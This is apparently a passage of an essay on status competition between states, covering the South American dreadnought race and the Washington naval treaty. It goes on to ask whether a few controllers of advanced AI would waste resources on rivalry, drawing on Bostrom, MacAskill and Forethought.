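Brazil's first order is the best evidence of a desire for rank. Its leaders wanted other countries to recognise it as an international power, and Boveda notes that it had no major dispute with Argentina when the programme began. Erhart quotes William Haggard, the British minister to Brazil, who blamed Brazil's "vanity" and "jealousy" and called the ships a "pure waste of money". Haggard was not neutral, because a war in the region would have hurt British trade. But even a Brazilian admiral who denied that the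 fleet was for show said Brazil's armaments should keep pace with its economic progress, which is an argument about rank more than danger.

The navy also neglected its crews. In November 1910 sailors on the new battleships mutinied against flogging and threatened to bombard Rio de Janeiro. The government agreed to their demands, then disabled the ships' guns. By 1912 rust was forming on the turrets and boilers. Many leading politicians wanted to sell the ships, but the president and his cabinet feared that a sale would hurt them politically.

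Brazil may also have bought its dreadnoughts for security. It had lost much of its fleet in civil conflicts, and both neighbours had better fleets. Erhart argues that its leaders also hoped to deter foreign powers from interfering and to settle border disputes from a position of strength. They bought a floating dock large enough to maintain the dreadnoughts, which they would hardly have needed if the ships were only for show.

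The security case is stronger for Argentina. Most of its trade passed through the River Plate, which a Brazilian fleet could blockade. Argentina's navy minister told congress in 1914 that the guns on its best older ships had an effective range of 2,000 metres, while Brazil's dreadnoughts could fire more than 10,000 metres. Haggard reported that Argentina would give up its planned ships if Brazil gave up its own, as one would expect of a government that mainly wanted safety.

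Pride may have mattered in Argentina too. Its president, José Figueroa Alcorta, said, "We cannot allow another South American country to surpass us in naval power," which could express either motive. In 1906 the businessman Ernesto Tornquist proposed that Brazil sell two of its three planned battleships so that Argentina, Brazil and Chile would have one each. The Argentine and Brazilian governments both rejected the idea.

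Brazil seems to have started the race largely for rank, and Argentina to have joined it largely out of fear. If so, the race resembles Amegashie's example of an ambitious contestant who draws in a more contented one. The total spent on an arms race therefore overstates how much the participants as a group want rank.

The race stopped because the First World War tied up the European shipyards that supplied the battleships, not because any country had enough of them. In March 1911 an Argentine envoy and Brazil's president made an unsigned gentlemen's agreement that neither country would buy another battleship. Boveda credits this with ending the race, but Brazil signed the contract for its fourteen-gun ship that June. It sold the unfinished ship in 1913, after coffee and rubber prices had fallen and other countries had begun building ships with bigger guns. Five months later it ordered a more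 powerful one. Brazil and Chile planned more battleships after the war but never built them, and by then the cost of maintaining the existing ones had made them unpopular.

### Costly goods and status deficits

In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Gilady applies Veblen's theory of conspicuous consumption to states. She uses case studies of expensive weapons, space programmes and foreign aid to argue that governments sometimes choose a costly option because it is costly, even when a cheaper one would do the same job. An Independent Institute review connects her argument with President Trump's 2018 announcement of a Space Force, which he said would be "great for the psyche of our country".

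The main weakness of this method is that outsiders may misjudge what a country needs. Erhart concludes that Thailand's aircraft carrier and the fighter jets bought by Angola and Uganda, which seem beyond those countries' means, each served at least partly as part of a wider military or diplomatic strategy. Case studies of apparent extravagance also cannot show what share of their budgets governments spend on prestige, or whether that share rises as they grow richer.

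*Status Deficits and War* (Renshon 2016) uses data on many countries to test whether a desire for status leads to conflict. It estimates each state's status from the diplomats other countries sent to it, and compares this with the status it might expect given its material power. States that fell short were more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes. Those that started conflicts and won tended to gain status over the next five to ten years.

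Renshon developed the argument in his 2017 book, *Fighting for Status*. A roundtable on the book in H-Diplo, a forum for scholars of international history, highlights his finding that a state's low status among its local peers predicts conflict better than low status in the world as a whole. This supports the idea that members of a small elite compare themselves mainly with one another.

The strongest objection is to Renshon's use of diplomatic recognition to measure status. Governments open embassies for trade as well as out of respect, and may withdraw diplomats from a country they no longer trust. A loss of trust could therefore cause both an apparent status deficit and a war, even if neither government cared about status. In *Remeasuring Status*, Yu (2025) also sees a gap between theories of status and how researchers measure it, and treats diplomatic recognition as only one component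 of status. Renshon's results are good evidence that status concerns accompany conflict, but little evidence of how much wealth states would spend on display.

### The Washington treaty as a cap

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. Japan's navy was taking about a third of the government's budget. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, some of them unfinished, if the other powers made comparable cuts.

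The treaty that followed in February 1922 set long-term limits on the total tonnage of these ships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which put the three largest navies at a ratio of 5:5:3. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five powers agreed not to start any for ten years.

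The treaty required governments to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be, and to make surplus ships unfit for war by fixed deadlines. It did not provide for inspectors, but governments could check much of this from public budgets and the reports of their naval attachés, since a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. Extra weight was easier to conceal, and Japan and Italy later built cruisers that exceeded the permitted 10,000 tons.

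The navies soon competed mainly over cruisers. The treaty limited the size and guns of these ships but not their number, and the navies began building many at or near the maximum size. Medieval limits on tower height had much the same weakness, since they left families free to build more towers. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to solve the problem. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, the United States wanted fewer but larger ones, and France and Italy did not take part.

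In 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed in London to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. France and Italy stayed out of these limits, because Italy demanded equality with France and France would not grant it. Even so, the treaties greatly reduced battleship building for about 15 years. Some of the money saved went into cruisers, but part of it was available for other uses.

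The original agreement was possible partly because only five governments had to agree, and they could all see what they would save. Britain had large war debts and faced a richer rival, so it accepted equality with the United States after more than a century of naval supremacy. This suggests that even a long-standing leader may give up sole first place if keeping it costs too much. The limits also stayed fairly close to the existing balance, so most of the powers did not have to accept a sharp fall in rank.

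Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but was offered 60. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages and knew that it would accept 60 if necessary. Japan accepted only after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, a promise that would make it harder for them to attack Japan. A limit on status displays may therefore depend on reassuring rivals about their safety as well as their rank.

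### The cost of signing for a lower place

Japan would have ranked third with either 60 or 70 per cent, so the dispute was about the size of the American and British lead. Japanese naval planners believed that 70 per cent would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and that 60 would not. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, still supported the treaty because the United States could afford to build far more ships in an open race. The lower ratio may have reduced Japan's prestige somewhat but left the country better placed than an open race would have.

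Other officers, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, resented the ratio as a danger and a humiliation. Their opposition grew after the London agreement, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it, Hamaguchi Osachi. He died the following year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it walked out of another conference in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

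Some scholars think a desire for status can explain such decisions. *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four books, summarises Steven Ward's argument that status best explains why rising powers try to overturn international orders. It also describes Michelle Murray's view that conflict escalates mainly when other states refuse to recognise a rising power's claims. Japan's demand for equality fits these theories, but Japan also had security reasons. After it invaded Manchuria in 1931, its leaders had more reason to expect war with the United States.

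A published ratio may make a lower rank harder to accept, because it turns an informal ranking into an official one. Each new conference also gives lower-ranked states another chance to challenge the ratio. Equal limits avoid this problem, but they require the strongest rival to give up its lead. In 1951 the United States sold two light cruisers each to Argentina, Brazil and Chile, partly to keep their navies balanced. Erhart reports that the sales prevented a major new cruiser race, but before the end of the decade Brazil and Argentina had each bought an aircraft carrier.

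## Arguments about a few controllers of advanced AI

A few people might one day control AI systems that can do nearly all the work of an economy and an army. People who write about such a group mostly mention status in passing, as an exception to a more hopeful view.

### Status in a world of plenty

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do almost anything and nobody needs to work. In a podcast interview about the book, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he explained why status would still be scarce in such a world. His example is two billionaires who both want the world's biggest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to add 20 metres to his. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. Bostrom thinks ordinary people have done something similar. They work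 perhaps a quarter less than when Keynes predicted a life of leisure, but they have used most of their extra productivity to consume more, and much of that consumption is of positional goods.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with whether people would still have a purpose once machines did everything better, and he treats rivalry over yachts as a side issue. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks he underrates it. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), Schwitzgebel points out that positional goods and control over other people stay scarce however good technology becomes. He also argues that once AI systems can copy themselves and pass on their designs, the fastest copiers will multiply, and even beings with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with them for space and energy. Those resources would be finite even if our descendants spread out at almost the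 speed of light.

The evolutionary argument applies best to a world with many actors. A few controllers who could stop anyone from releasing a self-copying system would escape the evolutionary pressure, although they would have to watch one another and everyone else. Schwitzgebel also thinks some of the competition could be friendly, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

Other accounts stress that abundance would remove much conflict. Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom’s predictions on life in an AI utopia* describes the book as exploring a future in which AI ends most competition for resources and most human conflict. Both views could be right. People have less reason to fight over water or farmland when there is plenty of both, but the two yacht owners were rivals even though they already had plenty.

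### What would make rivalry expensive

Members of this elite might live for centuries or longer with the same few rivals. Their contest would stay intense only if they stayed close in wealth. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows 0.1 per cent a year faster, it will be 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000. With a gap that wide, rivals who cared only about rank would have little left to compete for. The rivals might stay level if they divided everything within reach among themselves and none could take more.

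In *Long Views Are Competitive*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that anyone who plans far ahead should pay more attention to competition, because a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive for a year but may not survive for decades. He criticises people who claim to take a long view for assuming that someone can bring competition under control. Hanson is writing about survival, not status. Someone who fears falling behind over a thousand years should invest instead of building monuments, and that would delay generosity as well as display.

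Ambitious people may also be more likely to end up in control. Rob Wiblin, interviewing MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, suggested that anyone who gains supreme power has probably passed through some bad filters. MacAskill agreed and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. These men are better evidence of a desire for power than of rivalry among equals, because each made sure he had no equal at home. Selection would lead to expensive display only if the winners cared about beating their peers and went on caring after they had won. The filters would also be very different for the founder of an AI company, a general and an official who held the right post during a crisis.

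A monument in space has no obvious size limit, but a race to build the largest would become expensive only if small leads stopped counting as displays grew, and if neither owner found a better use for the money first. The builders in New York thought that a lead of two feet was enough. If each new yacht record is 10 metres longer than the last, the hundredth will be 1,200 metres, which would cost the owner of a galaxy practically nothing. If each is 5 per cent longer, the hundredth will be about 26 kilometres and the five-hundredth almost as long as Neptune's orbit is wide. Distance is another obstacle, because a rival on the far side of our galaxy would have to wait about 100,000 years for the monument's light to arrive.

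The controllers might also not need popular approval. Chiefs and big men relied on other people for goods and credit, and Roman politicians needed their votes. Bostrom expects advanced AI to leave almost no demand for human labour, so a controller might not need anyone's help. This would remove a limit on display but also a motive for it, since a ruler who does not fear the crowd has no need to put on games. Outsiders would be worse off either way, because rivalry had led to public gifts partly because rivals needed to please them.

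This reasoning assumes that AI systems will do whatever their owners want. MacAskill describes a spectrum from fully obedient AI to AI with goals entirely its own. He prefers AI in between, with some concern for society, and thinks it especially important how AI behaves when a person or group tries to seize power. An AI workforce that refused to exhaust a country's resources to build a monument could restrain a controller much as human followers once restrained a chief.

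### What might keep it cheap

Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break, and could find mutually beneficial deals with very little effort. Controllers who wanted to limit displays of status would then not have to trust one another. But a contract would not help if the leading rival preferred to keep competing, and controllers who can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice does not care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. A status rival could use the same kind of threat to demand deference. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion of this kind is his biggest worry about a future based on widely shared power and trade.

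An early agreement might be easier to reach than a late one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who bargain before they are very rich may get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once they have those goods, their remaining desires are much harder to satisfy. Early bargainers may also not know who will come out ahead, which would give them all a reason to accept equal limits.

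The elite could also settle rank by a game. Bostrom suggests that people in a solved world could set themselves arbitrary goals and make limits on the means part of the goal, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that this would work for sport. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia*, he imagines athletes with robot bodies, the richest of whom buys the best body and wins. Without robots, people could pay for better genes, and he thinks most "talent" would consist of arguments about the rules.

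Two equally rich controllers would then compete by spending again, on bodies instead of palaces. Money cannot influence a fair coin toss, but few people admire someone for winning one. A token can replace display only if the contest for it is hard to win with money and winning still shows something that the rivals respect.

Controllers might avoid status rivalry by wanting to be first at different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. They also warn that people with similar interests can have less to offer each other than people with different ones. Two people who want to promote the worship of different gods would gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.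 By the same reasoning, a controller who wants to be the greatest builder could coexist more easily with one who wants to be the greatest astronomer than with a rival builder.

Separate fields of status competition might not appear on their own, because the competing hierarchies that *Polycentric status contests* predicts come from markets, and markets might play little part in the lives of a few all-powerful people. A title that is easy to win because nobody else wants it may also fail to impress the one rival whose opinion matters.

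As in the contest models, a linear desire for something else would limit display more reliably if it never faded and outweighed the desire for a lead. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, February 2026) gives two reasons to expect such desires. First, under some standard technical assumptions, only linear theories let people judge the good they can do here without knowing what exists in distant galaxies. Second, someone who can affect only a tiny part of all the good in the universe can move only a short way along their value curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. The second reason is weaker for someone who controls a third of everything within human reach, unless much more lies outside it.

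People today rarely give a much larger share of their income when they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. Forethought suggests that they may set aside a fixed fraction for others. MacAskill is developing a moral theory in which each additional copy of a good life adds less value than the one before, and the total has an upper limit. A controller who accepted it might eventually run out of worthwhile things to do for others, although MacAskill says that under the theory, value can grow almost linearly with population until populations become enormous.

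Controllers might also change what they want. In his book, Bostrom imagines a future in which human nature is "fully malleable", so a person could decide to stop caring about rank. But someone who badly wants to be first has little reason to do so, especially if it means leaving first place to a rival. MacAskill points out that people could also alter themselves so that they never considered a different view. Two rivals might agree to change at the same time, or each might let a machine convince him that he had won. Alexander expects some people to reject artificial bliss as cheating, and they would probably reject an artificial victory too.

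The technology could also make rivalry worse. In the all-pay auction, a rival often stays out if he values first place less than his opponent does. A controller might therefore use the technology to make himself value first place more, and let the others know, to scare them off. If all the controllers did this, none would gain an advantage and they would all spend more.

### Why a million people can agree on what two cannot

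A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. By their own values, they all benefit no matter who pays for it, so each would rather let the others pay. Forethought illustrates this with a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, and other people's copies hardly at all.

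If each decides alone, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to switch, each loses one galaxy of copies, worth 1,000, and gains a million galaxies of the shared good, worth 1 each. This leaves each of them a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though they are almost entirely selfish.

The gain depends on how many people take part. With 1,000 people, each would give up copies worth 1,000 for shared goods worth 1,000 and be no better off. With three controllers, each would give up copies worth 1,000 for shared goods worth 3, so they would refuse. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones. It therefore favours spreading power widely, under a government that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. In another of its examples, 10 billion people with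 a total of $100 trillion spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate, while a lone dictator with the same money spends nothing on it.

Forethought offers this argument partly to answer an earlier worry that people would put status competitions and other private aims first. It says that if enough people care even slightly about a shared goal, they will move all their spending to it. This does not resolve the worry for a small elite that wants harmless private goods such as copies. Status display is different because each rival's spending harms the others.

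Suppose people can also use their galaxies for display, and a lead of one galaxy over a rival is worth 2,000. If they all display the same amount, nobody has a lead.

| What everyone does with their galaxy | Value to each of a million people | Value to each of two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to outdo the others | 0 | 0 |
| Makes copies of themselves | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Funds the shared good | 1,000,000 | 2 |

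Two controllers who spend everything on display get nothing from it, so both would gain from a cap, even if the shared good were the only other use for their galaxies. They would still need to enforce the cap, as in the contest models. By contrast, even 999 people would not gain by giving up their copies for the shared good.

A cap frees resources, but controllers still choose how to use them. In this example, they would switch from display to copies of themselves, which they value far more than the shared good. Each would be much better off, and nobody else would get anything. Controllers who did fund a shared goal might choose a bad one. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers as a possible shared goal, as well as turning vast regions of space into nature reserves, which it would consider worthless. It adds that people may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group on a goal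 they care about more, as nationalists might. A few rulers might find it easiest to agree on protecting their own rule.

Forethought finds that a dictator may fund more shared goods than even a well-coordinated public if private desires have a ceiling. Suppose each person wants a fixed amount for themselves and would give away the rest. A billion people would keep a billion such amounts, while three controllers would keep only three. If people instead give a fixed fraction of their wealth, the number of rulers does not affect the total given. The finding also depends on rulers not comparing themselves with anyone. Among rivals, the amount each wants to keep rises whenever another builds something bigger.

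Forethought also describes how even a lone dictator might come to fund shared goods. The universe may contain huge numbers of beings who reason as she does but are too far away for her to affect. If she treats her own choice as evidence of theirs, she may decide as though she were choosing for all of them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to decide.

The same reasoning could restrain a display contest. If a controller's rival thinks exactly as she does, he will build whenever she builds, so she should not expect to gain a lead. But this would work only if the two thought very much alike. Forethought says that even a 1 per cent correlation could matter when it applies to enough distant beings. With a single rival, the same correlation would reduce her expected lead by only 1 per cent.

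### Rulers who are allies

The controllers might be partners who took power together. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that some people who fear catastrophe from misaligned AI or biological weapons want very few people to hold power during the most dangerous years, so such a partnership could even begin as a safety measure. MacAskill opposes this much concentration. He thinks a small group with total power would be less likely to re-examine its values, because people tend to do that through contact with others. Wiblin added that such contact works especially well between equals, which would give a partnership some advantage over a lone ruler.

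Shared rule is most likely to reduce rivalry while the partners need one another. As long as they have a common enemy, they can take pride in what they achieve together. Once they have defeated everyone else, they have only one another to compare themselves with, and they may be the only people who can overthrow one another. Octavian, Antony and Lepidus took joint control of Rome in 43 BC and defeated their main enemies over the next seven years. Octavian then forced Lepidus out, and in 31 BC he defeated Antony.

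Sparta, by contrast, had two kings at a time for centuries. The royal houses often quarrelled, but other officials could put a king on trial, so it was hard for either king to take all the power. A few controllers of advanced AI might have nobody with the authority to restrain them in this way.

Partners can also keep newcomers out while still competing with each other. A reader's comment on Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias compares the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council to crime families that work together to stop new ones from forming. Even if the comparison is fair, two of the five spent decades competing over missiles and space travel.

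AI might make a partnership more stable than Rome's if its members could build military systems that acted only with everyone's consent, so that no partner could use them to overthrow another. In the contest models, very rich rivals with a cause spent far more on the struggle when the loser forfeited everything than when coming second hurt only their pride. A secure partnership could therefore free a great deal of wealth for such rivals. Partners who each wanted an ever larger lead would be safer too, but they would not spend less on the contest. They might even spend more on display because they would no longer need to keep reserves for a war.
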